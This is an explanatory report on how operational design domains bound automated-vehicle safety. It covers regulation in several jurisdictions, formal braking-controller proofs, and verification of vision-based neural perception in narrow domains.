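The vehicle has to recognise the conditions of its ODD, respond when one of them no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the ODD. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. The list isn't exhaustive, but it omits the road surface, so a car might check every listed condition on a clear, dry morning and still be on black ice.

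At the boundary of its domain, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop in the safest possible place. The regulation's target is to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres and 3.5 seconds. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

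The standard of safety also depends on the ODD. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the domain. Restricting the domain to easier driving therefore also lowers the risk that the vehicle is allowed. For example, a shuttle restricted to an empty campus has to be at least as safe as a human driver there, where human drivers rarely hit anyone.

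Automated valet parking, the narrowest of the three uses, was the first to have its limits relaxed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rule in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the limits on how many such vehicles a manufacturer could have approved. It probably helped that a car park has walls, low speeds and an operator who can control access.

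### Does approval settle anything?

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how automated vehicles will behave, and identifies three changes in the 2022 regulation. Operational design domains limit the scope of automated driving. Tests based on traffic scenarios judge the whole system's behaviour instead of the mechanisms inside it. Road testing and surveillance after sale remove the line between testing a vehicle and deploying it. In Eriksson's account, regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology after launch, and the public become subjects of an experiment with no end date.

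Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, using accident data where they exist, and must have a process for handling new traffic scenarios throughout the system's life. This process would be unnecessary if approval established that the assumptions hold everywhere in the domain. Approval examines p₁ and p₃ in some detail, but much of the evidence about p₂, the probability that an assumption fails inside the domain, has to come from driving on the road.

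To get approval, a manufacturer must still show, before launch, that the vehicle can cope with every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario in its ODD. Medicines also reach the market with some risks unknown, and regulators watch for side effects afterwards. But the comparison supports Eriksson on one point, because a cyclist can't refuse to share a street with a new vehicle the way a patient can refuse a new drug.

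Surveillance is also slow to detect rare harm. If a fleet of 1,000 vehicles covers 50 million kilometres in a year without a fatal crash, that rules out only a rate above about six per 100 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. The United States has fewer than one road death per 100 million kilometres driven, so a year without a fatal crash would not show that the fleet was as safe as ordinary traffic.

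Near misses occur more often than crashes, and regulators hope to learn from them sooner. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research to the UN group in October 2026 that tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. The scores are encouraging, but they come from human driving, and an automated system may get into dangerous situations that neither measure detects.

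Systems that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions make the uncertainty harder to reduce. Japan told the same group that these systems respond flexibly and rely less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy, but that investigators struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. These systems also complicate updates. One UN discussion document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. The Netherlands has instead proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, which would avoid re-approving each update. Auditing would be quicker but would leave more of the checking to the company, including any check that the retrained model still suits the declared domain.

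### National rules

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving features for specified locations and circumstances. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and an authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

California regulates the domain through permits. To deploy driverless vehicles, a company must declare its ODD to the Department of Motor Vehicles and certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The company needs further approval to widen the domain. Waymo's statement is such a declaration, so its vague exclusion of "widespread" snow and ice is a problem for the regulator too.

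In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. Federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA began to update that guidance on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year. The proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, but none is about the ODD, which NHTSA's 2016 policy had asked manufacturers to document. Crash reports, however, are compulsory. In March, NHTSA (2026) sought to extend its reporting requirements for three years and streamline them to focus on safety-critical information.

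China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the powertrain, which discourages people from ignoring the request and carrying on.

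A separate, voluntary Chinese standard, GB/T 45312-2025, defines "operational design conditions", which combine the ODD with the state of the driver and the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China had earlier proposed the term at the UN because it was concerned that the ODD didn't cover dependence on the driver's status.

This matters for a Level 3 car because its safety argument may assume that somebody can take over when the rain starts. If the driver is asleep or the windscreen wipers have failed, that assumption is false even though the road, speed and weather all match the ODD. Under the Chinese definition, the car is already outside its permitted conditions.

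## How does a narrower domain make a safety proof possible?

A speed cap or a ban on driving in snow helps a proof only if it limits a quantity that the proof uses. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) give a small example, a safety proof for a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h. They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The theorem covers infinitely many possible journeys, which test driving cannot do.

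### One controller checks another

The software that does the everyday driving might be a neural network or something else too complicated to verify, so Selvaraj and colleagues treat this *nominal controller* as a black box that requests an acceleration. Their only assumption about it is that each request lies between fixed limits. A second, much simpler *safety controller* either passes each request on or replaces it with hard braking. Only the safety controller needs a proof. If it works and the other assumptions hold, even a badly trained nominal controller can't make the car hit an obstacle in front.

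A third component, which they call situation assessment, supplies a *critical position*: the point on the road by which the car must have stopped. This might be a stop line or the back of a stationary lorry. If x is the car's position, c the critical position and v the car's speed, the requirement is:

if x ≥ c, then v = 0

The car may reach the critical position, but only if it is standing still when it gets there.

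No controller can meet this requirement from every starting point. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall will hit it. The proof therefore has to assume a minimum distance at which a critical position can first appear, and that distance depends on how quickly the car can stop.

### The minimal safe distance

Selvaraj and colleagues prove five versions of the controller safe. In Model 1, the simplest, the safety controller makes a decision at least once every T seconds. In between, the worst the car can do is accelerate at a, the highest rate the nominal controller may request. After that it can brake at rate b. The minimal safe distance covers both phases:

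msd(T) = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first term is the distance the car covers in T seconds at its current speed, and the second is the extra distance from accelerating. The third is the distance it needs to stop from its new speed, v + aT. If c − x is at least msd(T), the safety controller passes the request on; otherwise it brakes.

Suppose the cycle T is 0.1 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the braking rate is 5 m/s². At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the three terms are 2.78, 0.01 and 78.28 metres, which add up to about 81 metres. At 50 km/h the total is about 21 metres. Halving the speed cuts the distance to roughly a quarter, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Cycle length matters less, although a half-second cycle would increase the distance at 100 km/h to 97 metres.

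Setting T to zero leaves msd(0) = v²/(2b), which is the braking distance alone. The assumption about the environment is that when situation assessment reports a critical position, that position is at least this far ahead. At 100 km/h the distance is 77 metres, so a driver who cuts in much closer can make the assumption false.

Model 2 adds a permitted speed at the critical position, such as the start of a 50 km/h zone. With the same figures, slowing from 100 to 50 km/h takes about 62 metres.

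### Why the test is enough

A proof can't go through every journey one by one, so KeYmaera X relies on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that each cycle keeps true. Users have to supply the invariant themselves, and Selvaraj and colleagues describe finding it, along with suitable assumptions, as the main effort. For Model 1 it is

c − x ≥ v²/(2b)

or, in words, the car can still stop in time. The proof has three parts.

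The first part is easy, because the model assumes that the car starts in a position from which it can stop.

The second part shows that one cycle preserves the invariant. If the safety controller passes the request on, the gap was at least msd(T). The car travels no more than the sum of the formula's first two terms during the cycle, so the remaining gap is at least the third term, which is enough to stop from the highest speed the car can have reached. If the safety controller brakes instead, the car covers vt − bt²/2 metres in t seconds and its braking distance falls by the same amount, so the gap is still long enough for it to stop.

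The third part is that the invariant implies the requirement. If the car is at or beyond the critical position, c − x is zero or negative. Since v²/(2b) can't be negative, the inequality can hold only if both sides are zero, so the car is standing still.

A car travelling at 100 km/h just passes the test when it is 81.1 metres from the critical position. In the worst case, it speeds up slightly and covers 2.8 metres before the next decision, leaving 78.3 metres, which is exactly its braking distance. The next test fails, so the car brakes for 5.6 seconds and stops at the critical position.

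Model 3 is less conservative because it uses the acceleration that the nominal controller requested instead of the highest one allowed. At a steady 100 km/h, this lets the safety controller intervene about a metre later. KeYmaera X also proved that Model 3 never needs a longer distance than Model 1, whatever the speed, cycle or brakes.

### How limits on speed and weather become sensor requirements

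Because a car can't detect obstacles beyond its sensor range, Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, assume a fictitious stationary obstacle at the limit of visibility, which depends on the weather and the curvature of the road. If the safety controller makes the same assumption, the car can hold its speed only while the minimal safe distance fits within its sensor range.

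| Speed | Distance on a dry road (braking at 5 m/s²) | Distance on a slippery road (braking at 2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 51 m |
| 100 km/h | 81 m | 198 m |
| 130 km/h | 135 m | 333 m |

Suppose a car's sensors reliably detect a stationary obstacle 100 metres away. That is far enough for the car to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road, but on a slippery road it would need about 200 metres. The designers could exclude slippery roads from the ODD, or keep them and cap the speed there at about 70 km/h, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 100 metres. Either restriction reduces the required detection range to one the sensors can provide.

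The theorem is the same in every cell of the table. KeYmaera X proved it for all positive values of a, b and T, so it holds on ice as well as on dry tarmac. The cells differ in whether situation assessment can report obstacles early enough for the assumption to hold. In this example, limits on speed and weather secure the second premise, that the assumptions hold throughout the domain.

Other restrictions make the first premise, the proof itself, easier to establish. The model describes a single lane and has no steering, junctions or oncoming traffic. It represents the car's motion with two numbers, position and speed. A wider domain would need more variables and a more complicated invariant. Selvaraj and colleagues already expect delays and disturbances to make suitable invariants harder to find, even though their language can express both.

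The braking rate is a constant in the model, so the car must be able to achieve it everywhere in the domain. Suppose a car starts to brake from 100 km/h on a dry road with exactly the 77 metres it needs to stop, but after 40 metres it reaches ice that limits braking to 2 m/s². It passes the critical position at about 54 km/h. If a domain permits "mostly dry" roads, the model therefore has to use the braking rate for the slippery patches.

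Sensors also get worse with age, so the detection range in UN Regulation 157 has to allow for wear over the system's lifetime. A sensor that reaches 100 metres when new but 80 metres after ten years then falls slightly short of the range needed for 100 km/h on a dry road.

### What the proof reveals about the domain

The proof can also reveal limits that nobody had thought of. Under the equations of motion alone, a braking car would stop and then accelerate backwards, so Selvaraj and colleagues added the condition that speed is never negative. The theorem therefore covers only cars that don't roll back. They conclude that the ODD should exclude roads where a car might roll back, such as those that are both steep and slippery.

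Whether a car rolls back on a slope depends on the combination of gradient and friction, which a designer working through a checklist might have treated separately. A car with all its wheels locked slides backwards if the gradient exceeds the coefficient of friction. On a road slippery enough to limit braking to 2 m/s², that happens on slopes steeper than about 20%.

Downhill gradients also increase the minimal safe distance. On a 10% descent, gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 1 m/s², which raises the distance at 100 km/h from 81 to about 101 metres. The car with 100-metre sensors would then need a gradient limit even on dry roads.

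Selvaraj and colleagues also turn the assumptions into requirements for the other components:

- The nominal controller must keep its requests within the fixed limits.
- Situation assessment must report a critical position no closer than the braking distance.
- Vehicle control must carry out the acceleration that the safety controller chooses.

If the first two conditions are met, the safety controller must choose a safe acceleration. This is a contract of the kind described earlier, and the theorem proves it.

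The requirement on situation assessment in effect applies to the sensors and the domain, because software cannot increase the distance at which a hazard appears. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, the only correct report is ten metres. Selvaraj and colleagues propose writing down a particular method of situation assessment and trying to prove that it meets the requirement, since the attempt should show what sensor range and ODD conditions the method needs.

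Their simplest method places the critical position near the closest object, as if that object might stop dead at any moment. (As printed, the formula adds the desired gap to the object's position instead of subtracting it. A positive gap would put the stopping point beyond the object, and the theorem about the safety controller would still be true.)

A less cautious method assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than some limit. If that car is travelling at 100 km/h and can brake at no more than 9.8 m/s², it travels at least 39 metres before it stops, so the following car needs a gap of about 42 metres instead of 81. The domain must then exclude cases where the car in front stops faster than its brakes allow, for example because it hits a lorry.

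Bozga and Sifakis prove a more ambitious result, which covers merging, overtaking, traffic lights and all-way stops for any number of vehicles. The invariant is that each vehicle's braking distance fits within the free space ahead of it. To keep the model small, they divide driving into three types of situation and prove a policy safe for each, rather than restricting the system to one kind of road.

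They list several assumptions they call mild. Junctions and merging points must be far enough apart that a vehicle never sees more than one ahead. A vehicle at the entrance to a junction must be able to see all of it. The furthest visible point must never move back towards the vehicle. Each of these assumptions excludes some real roads or weather. For example, driving into a fog bank violates the last one. At the braking rate in their examples, 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 113 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so if visibility suddenly drops to 50 metres, it can no longer stop within the road it can see.

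The proof's strongest assumption is that every vehicle follows the same policies. It also assumes that nobody on a priority road exceeds the speed limit. The result therefore covers a wide variety of roads but only a narrow range of traffic.

Computer search can also help find such conditions. In *Counterexample‑Guided Safety Contracts for Autonomous Driving*, DeCastro, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018) look for a trajectory that ends in a collision, then calculate everything the automated car could do while avoiding it. They derive a contract from the result and repeat the process. The contracts guarantee safety relative to probabilistic models of traffic, so any errors in those models carry over to the guarantees. DeCastro and colleagues also use the method to study how relaxing a traffic rule affects safety.

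### Why a guarantee survives narrowing but not widening

As the two-car contract showed, removing permitted inputs can't break a proof. Phan-Minh (2021) states the rule for whole environments in *Contract-based Design*, a doctoral thesis from the California Institute of Technology.

An environment suits a contract if the contract's assumption allows everything that can happen in that environment. The guarantee then holds there, and in any more restricted version of that environment, without a new proof. If one possible sequence of events falls outside the assumption, the proof doesn't cover the environment, though the component might still behave well in it.

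A company that has established its safety case for 100 km/h can cap its cars at 80 km/h without new evidence. It can also use a safety case for slippery roads on dry ones, because a car can always brake more gently than the road permits. Raising the speed cap or moving from dry roads to slippery ones requires new evidence. If a car's safety case assumes braking at 5 m/s², it provides no guarantee on ice, however many kilometres the car has driven on dry roads.

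The rule applies to the assumption, which is not quite the same as the ODD. If an ODD omits something the assumption depends on, narrowing the ODD in other respects won't necessarily help. In the shuttle example, the ODD omits the delivery gate, and lowering the shuttle's speed cap doesn't stop a van from coming through that gate.

### The cost of narrowing

A smaller domain leaves less to model and fewer places where an assumption can fail, so narrowing tends to reduce p₁ and p₂. But it usually increases p₃, the probability that the vehicle leaves the domain.

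Suppose a car meets rain on average once every 20 hours of driving, a stretch without lane markings once every 10 hours, and roadworks once every 5. If its domain excludes only rain, it reaches the domain's boundary every 20 hours on average. If the domain excludes all three, it reaches the boundary about every 3 hours, because the rates add.

Regulation 157 lists seven conditions for switching on a lane-keeping system, and if any of them is lost, the system must normally ask the driver to take over at once. The conditions are suitable surroundings, the right kind of road, a driver in the seat with the belt fastened, a driver who is available, a working data recorder, a passed self-check and no relevant faults. Each condition protects some assumption in the safety argument, and losing it takes the system outside its domain. For example, the driver counts as available only if at least two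 signs, such as blinking or head movements, have confirmed it in the last 30 seconds, so a sleepy driver can end automated driving even when the road is suitable.

Restrictions are much easier to keep when they apply to conditions the vehicle controls. A car can always obey a speed cap, so the cap doesn't force it to leave its domain, whereas a limit on rain can because the car doesn't control the weather. Lowering the cap can also allow the domain to include more weather. The car with 100-metre sensors has to exclude slippery roads at 100 km/h but not at 50 km/h, though at the lower speed a 20-kilometre trip takes 24 minutes instead of 12.

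Whether it helps to exclude a condition outside the vehicle's control depends on how well the vehicle handles leaving the domain. Suppose that excluding rain lowers p₂ from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 5,000 but raises p₃ from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20. The bound on the probability that the guarantee fails, p₁ + p₂ + p₃, becomes far worse. But if the vehicle comes to a safe stop after all but one in 10,000 exits, unhandled exits occur on only 1 trip in 200,000. If p₃ counts only unhandled exits, narrowing the domain is clearly worthwhile, but it isn't for a vehicle without a reliable fallback.

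Ordinary contracts guarantee nothing once a system leaves its operational design domain. Phan-Minh gives the example of a garage where robot valets guarantee a maximum waiting time, assuming each can park at a certain speed. If one car gets a flat tyre, that assumption is false, and the contract, read strictly, allows all the other valets to stop work.

Phan-Minh's remedy is a *reactive contract*, which has several assumptions, a guarantee for each, and rules for switching between them. A car might have one guarantee for dry roads at 100 km/h and another for slippery roads at 50 km/h. The theory requires that the system can tell from its first observation which assumption applies. This is hard for a car, because black ice and wet tarmac can look the same to a camera.

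### Contracts that hold for the wrong reason

A guarantee that holds for every subset of its assumption also holds for the empty set. Any component, even a car without brakes, therefore satisfies a contract whose assumption is never true. Logicians call such a contract *vacuously* true.

This can happen without an obvious mistake. A car that always drives at 100 km/h on slippery roads with 100-metre sensors has a braking distance of 193 metres, so any stationary obstacle is already too close when the car first detects it. The contract assumes that critical positions appear beyond the braking distance. Because this assumption is false for every such obstacle, the car meets its contract even though it hits all of them. An ODD with contradictory conditions has the same effect on a larger scale, since a proof over an empty domain can guarantee anything.

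A model can also leave out only the dangerous cases. Selvaraj and colleagues found an example while developing Model 3. Suppose a car is moving at 1 m/s with 0.12 metres left, and the nominal controller requests gentle braking at 3 m/s². The next decision is a second away. The car needs 0.17 metres to stop at that rate, so the safety controller should reject the request. Under their first formula, the safety controller accepted it, because the formula effectively had the car stop and then reverse for the rest of the second.

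The attempt to prove Model 3 needed a separate formula for cars that stop partway through a cycle. If the model had allowed only complete cycles, KeYmaera X would have accepted the faulty formula. Speed can't go below zero in the model, so a car that stopped early would never complete its cycle, and the proof would not cover it.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies two more errors of this kind. Both involve a faulty safety controller that checks whether the car will pass the obstacle before the next decision, but not whether the car will then have room to brake.

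In the first case, a stationary car is one metre from an obstacle, with a one-second cycle. The controller lets it accelerate at 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. At the assumed braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop, so it should crash. But the model assumes that obstacles are never closer than the braking distance, and it chooses a new obstacle position in every cycle. The new position must therefore be at least 0.54 metres away. KeYmaera X proves the controller safe because the model moves the obstacle whenever the car would otherwise be too close to stop.

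The remedy is to require an invariant strong enough that the obstacle could always stay where it is. The faulty controller can then no longer be proved safe. The Model 1 proof meets this requirement because its invariant is the same inequality as its assumption about obstacles, so an obstacle that stays still never violates the assumption.

In the second case, the designers assume too much about the nominal controller. They assume it never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. Obstacles are always at least that far away, so the car can't reach one in a single cycle whatever the safety controller does. The theorem is therefore true, but it isn't evidence that the safety controller works.

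One precaution is to prove that at least one safe run of the model exists. This rules out contradictory assumptions, but the second faulty model passes because it has many runs. A better check is to remove the safety controller and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on the controller. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues also corrected the controller by including the braking distance in its test, and the corrected version passed both checks.

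Designers could repeat the second check each time they narrow a domain. A proof that succeeds without the controller can still be valid. For example, walls alone may keep pedestrians safe from an airport people mover, in which case the safety case needs evidence about the walls.

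## What has been proved about systems in narrow domains?

The braking proof assumed that the obstacle's position was known. A guarantee for the whole system must also cover the component that finds the obstacle, which is often a neural network processing camera images. Railways largely avoid this problem because signals set how far a train may go, and engineers were proving large railway systems correct in the 1990s. For systems that rely on cameras, the proofs so far cover short manoeuvres, mostly in simulation and with nothing else moving nearby.

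### Rail and aircraft

Paris Métro line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains and platform doors to keep people off the track. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, in which engineers refine a mathematical specification into code and prove each step correct. The project needed about 28,000 proofs. They establish that the code meets its specification, but not that the specification covers every hazard or that the doors and brakes work.

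On main lines, the European Train Control System gives each train a movement authority, which ends at a point the train must not pass. André Platzer and Jan-David Quesel proved in 2009 that a model of this system keeps trains within their authority. The problem resembles the one for the car, but the signalling system supplies the critical position, so the train doesn't have to recognise anything. The train still needs enough grip to stop in time. In October 2021, a train near Salisbury in England slid past a red signal on slippery rails and hit another train.

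Aircraft collision avoidance relies on procedure rather than physical track. Transponders report where other aircraft are, and the system chooses from a short list of instructions. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran reported on an early version of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks replaced a large lookup table. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and that the other aircraft flies straight. Even under these favorable assumptions, they found collisions.

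### Replacing the camera with a model

A proof can't work by checking every possible camera image one by one. A common type of vision network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, and Hsieh (2023) calculates in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* that the number of possible inputs has about 362,000 digits. Most of these inputs are noise that no camera would record, so the proof needs a description of the images that a camera would record.

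Some researchers use a generative network, which produces an image from a few numbers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe a standard example in which an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s on a runway 20 metres wide. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline from an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image, and a simple rule sets the steering using these estimates. The aircraft should stay on the runway for 16 seconds.

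Katz and colleagues introduced this example in 2022. Their generator produces the image from the true distance and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else affecting the image. Joining the generator to the vision network gives a single network with four inputs, which standard tools can analyse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the combined network as a test case. The task is to show that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler approximation, but this alone doesn't establish that the aircraft stays on the runway.

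Akinwande and colleagues' own proofs are about emergency braking. A car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, travelling at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), and has to stop before reaching it. One neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second.

The researchers divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. They first searched each cell for a crash. If they found none, they calculated a region containing every position and speed the car could reach from that cell, for every image the generator could produce. If no position in that region touches the obstacle, the whole cell is safe.

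| Images and method | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, new method | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new method | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The car's dynamics alone determine the result for most of these cells. From roughly 3,800 cells, the car stops in time whatever the networks do, because in the model it slows at 2.53 m/s² even with the brakes off. In roughly 3,300 others, even full braking, at 7.93 m/s², would be too late from at least part of the cell. The networks determine the result in only about 2,900 cells, and with grey images they fail in about 150 of those.

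The colour images make the proof easier to relate to an ODD. The grey generator varies its images using four numbers with no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or light the proof covers. In the colour version, the number that varies is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, a range that a designer could copy into a domain specification. All but three of the undecided colour cells were still awaiting analysis, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

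A more accurate vision network also makes the proof harder. The network used for the colour result has an average distance error of 0.38 metres, and the method proved 120 cells safe with that network in about ten GPU-hours. With a larger network, whose average error is 0.17 metres, the method proved only 10 cells safe.

The proof assumes that the generated images include whatever the real camera would record. Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour generator on drives in one simulated town and compared its images with unseen frames. The similarity score was 0.82, where 1 means identical. They acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee relating the generator's images to the camera's.

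### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids modelling images altogether. It limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and network produce when the true state is x and the conditions are e. Let M(x) be the set of estimates allowed in that state. M is a perception contract for a set of conditions E if two things are true:

- In every state x that the proof covers, o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every e in E.
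- The system is safe as long as every estimate lies in M(x).

Engineers test the first of these and prove the second. If M(x) is large, the network easily satisfies it, but the controller may receive estimates too poor for safe control. If no M works for all of E, engineers can narrow the domain by removing conditions from E.

Li, Yang and colleagues automated this narrowing in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). One of their two cases is an aircraft landing by camera on a known runway. It starts 2.3 km out and 120 m up, flies at 10 m/s, and must stay within a corridor that shrinks towards the touchdown point. The conditions are ambient light brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and sun angle, from about −6° to 34°.

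The proof failed for the full range but succeeded after 12 rounds of removing conditions and splitting up the starting positions. The algorithm had removed much of the range where ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a patch of nearly normal light with the sun at about 14° to 23°, where glare hid the runway markings from the network. The network worked well at the same sun angles in dimmer light. A specification with one range for brightness and another for sun angle can't describe the conditions that remain. It has to restrict combinations of the two, like the rule about snow and parking location in the earlier example.

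The narrowing removed dangerous conditions. The aircraft stayed in its corridor in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but left it in 8 out of 10 landings under the removed ones. From a second set of starting positions, the algorithm found no safe contract and returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

But the contract is only approximately true. Li, Yang and colleagues wanted at least 90% of estimates to satisfy it. To be 99.9% sure of that, with a margin of one percentage point, they needed ln(1000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% satisfied the contract.

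The theorem covers a landing only if every estimate in it stays within the contract. In the 30 safe landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The evidence for landings with estimates outside the contract therefore comes from the simulation, and 30 successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

The other case, a drone flying through gates, needed a narrower domain and a weaker contract. The drone's vision was so sensitive to fog and dim light that the target was for the contract to cover only 70% of its estimates. After 23 rounds, the proof succeeded for a small region around clear air and full light. The drone completed all 20 simulated flights inside that region and failed 19 of 20 outside it.

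*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. Hsieh applies a similar approach to lane tracking and to a farm robot that follows rows of maize, and uses sampling to estimate how often the real perception system departs from the model.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

Tests can't show that a network's error never exceeds a limit, so some researchers use a technique called conformal prediction to prove a claim about most runs instead. In the simplest version, an engineer records the largest error in each of 1,500 runs and takes the 1,426th smallest of these as the limit. The error in a new run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that limit, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the others.

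Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, applied a refined version to a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers round a corner using lidar, a laser range sensor. The car's perception is worst near the corner, so they set separate error limits for different parts of the track. They then calculated, with 95% confidence, where the car could go in five seconds from a starting box of 0.2 by 1 metre. In their model, the tyres never slip.

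Even this small problem took days of computing. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever the error limits allow either direction, the calculation has to follow both. With at most 25 branches at a time, the calculation took 49 hours and certified a safe distance of 9 cm. Raising the limit to 50 branches increased the time to 74 hours and the certified distance to 20 cm.

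Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measured what happens when conditions change. In one experiment, a simulated agent in a 12 × 12 area had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. They built a probabilistic model from recorded estimates and proved that the agent succeeds at least 58% of the time. In unchanged conditions, it always succeeded. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units, its success rate fell to 50.5%, below the proved minimum, and at 3 units it was 2.5%.

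They also used new data to calculate how confident one could be that the old model still applied. This confidence was between 65% and 78% in unchanged conditions and zero for all ten shifts they tested. This separates the two groups cleanly, but they left out shifts smaller than 2.45 because they couldn't label those cases conclusively. A designer would need those cases to decide where the domain should end.

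Peper and colleagues also studied Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth between two hills to gather enough speed to climb one. They proved a 99.9% chance of reaching the top, but the starting states they report are already close to it. From one of them, the car would need only about four steps at top speed to get there.

### A highway with other drivers

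Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta included moving traffic in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*. Their domain is a three-lane highway in the CARLA driving simulator, where an existing AI agent, InterFuser, drives the automated car and there are two other cars. They wrote contracts for the surroundings, perception and control, and a model checker proved within seconds that these contracts together rule out a crash.

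Goyal and colleagues had to tune the contracts to be strong enough for the proof to succeed but weak enough that acceptable behaviour in the simulator didn't violate them. For example, the car has to brake when the gap ahead is no more than its braking distance plus one metre. The model checker found that the gap could shrink from above this limit to below the braking distance in one-second step, before the rule had required any braking. The researchers added a contract for the surroundings that rules out such a jump, and the proof succeeded.

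Goyal and colleagues then simulated 144 traffic situations in two kinds of weather, 288 runs in all. The car crashed in 62. Perception violated its contract in 169 runs and control in 127. The added contract failed in 146 runs, just over half, because other cars cut in too close. The researchers chose varied traffic situations to test the agent, so this isn't the failure rate to expect in real traffic. They kept the contract as it was because relaxing it to allow cut-ins would have weakened the guarantee.

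Goyal and colleagues conclude that their assumptions about the surroundings were correct, because none failed during the final dangerous period before a crash. This is weak evidence, because the added contract applies only while the car is not yet in danger and so can't fail during that period.

InterFuser detects cars only up to 20 metres ahead, which may explain some of the crashes. At the study's braking rate of 4.6 m/s², a car can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 49 km/h or less. In all but one of the crashes, the car never had enough room to stop during the dangerous period. A speed cap would probably have prevented some of these crashes, though not those that followed a very close cut-in.

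### How narrow the domains were

Li and colleagues' survey suggests that the assumptions in these cases are typical. They gave each assumption one or more labels. About 54% of the labels concern the model, such as whether it is accurate enough, 8.5% concern sensing and perception, and 7% concern the environment and other agents. Many safety guarantees also hold only from certain starting states, as in the braking example.

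The survey doesn't count how often researchers check their assumptions. The camera and lidar studies described here tested their assumptions to some extent, but by sampling and mostly in simulation. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how a guarantee changes as its sensing assumptions are tightened or relaxed.

The properties specified for these systems are also narrow. In *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) found that most of the papers they reviewed specify only safety, mainly avoiding collisions, keeping a minimum gap and staying in lane or on the road. A car could satisfy most of these requirements without moving.

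| System | Time covered | Other moving agents | What varies besides the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 16 s | none | details of the image |
| Emergency braking, colour | 12 s | none | height of the sun |
| Landing | about 4 min | none | ambient light, angle of the sun |
| Racing car | 5 s | none | lidar error |
| Highway | no limit in the proof; at least 30 s per simulation | two cars | traffic, two kinds of weather |

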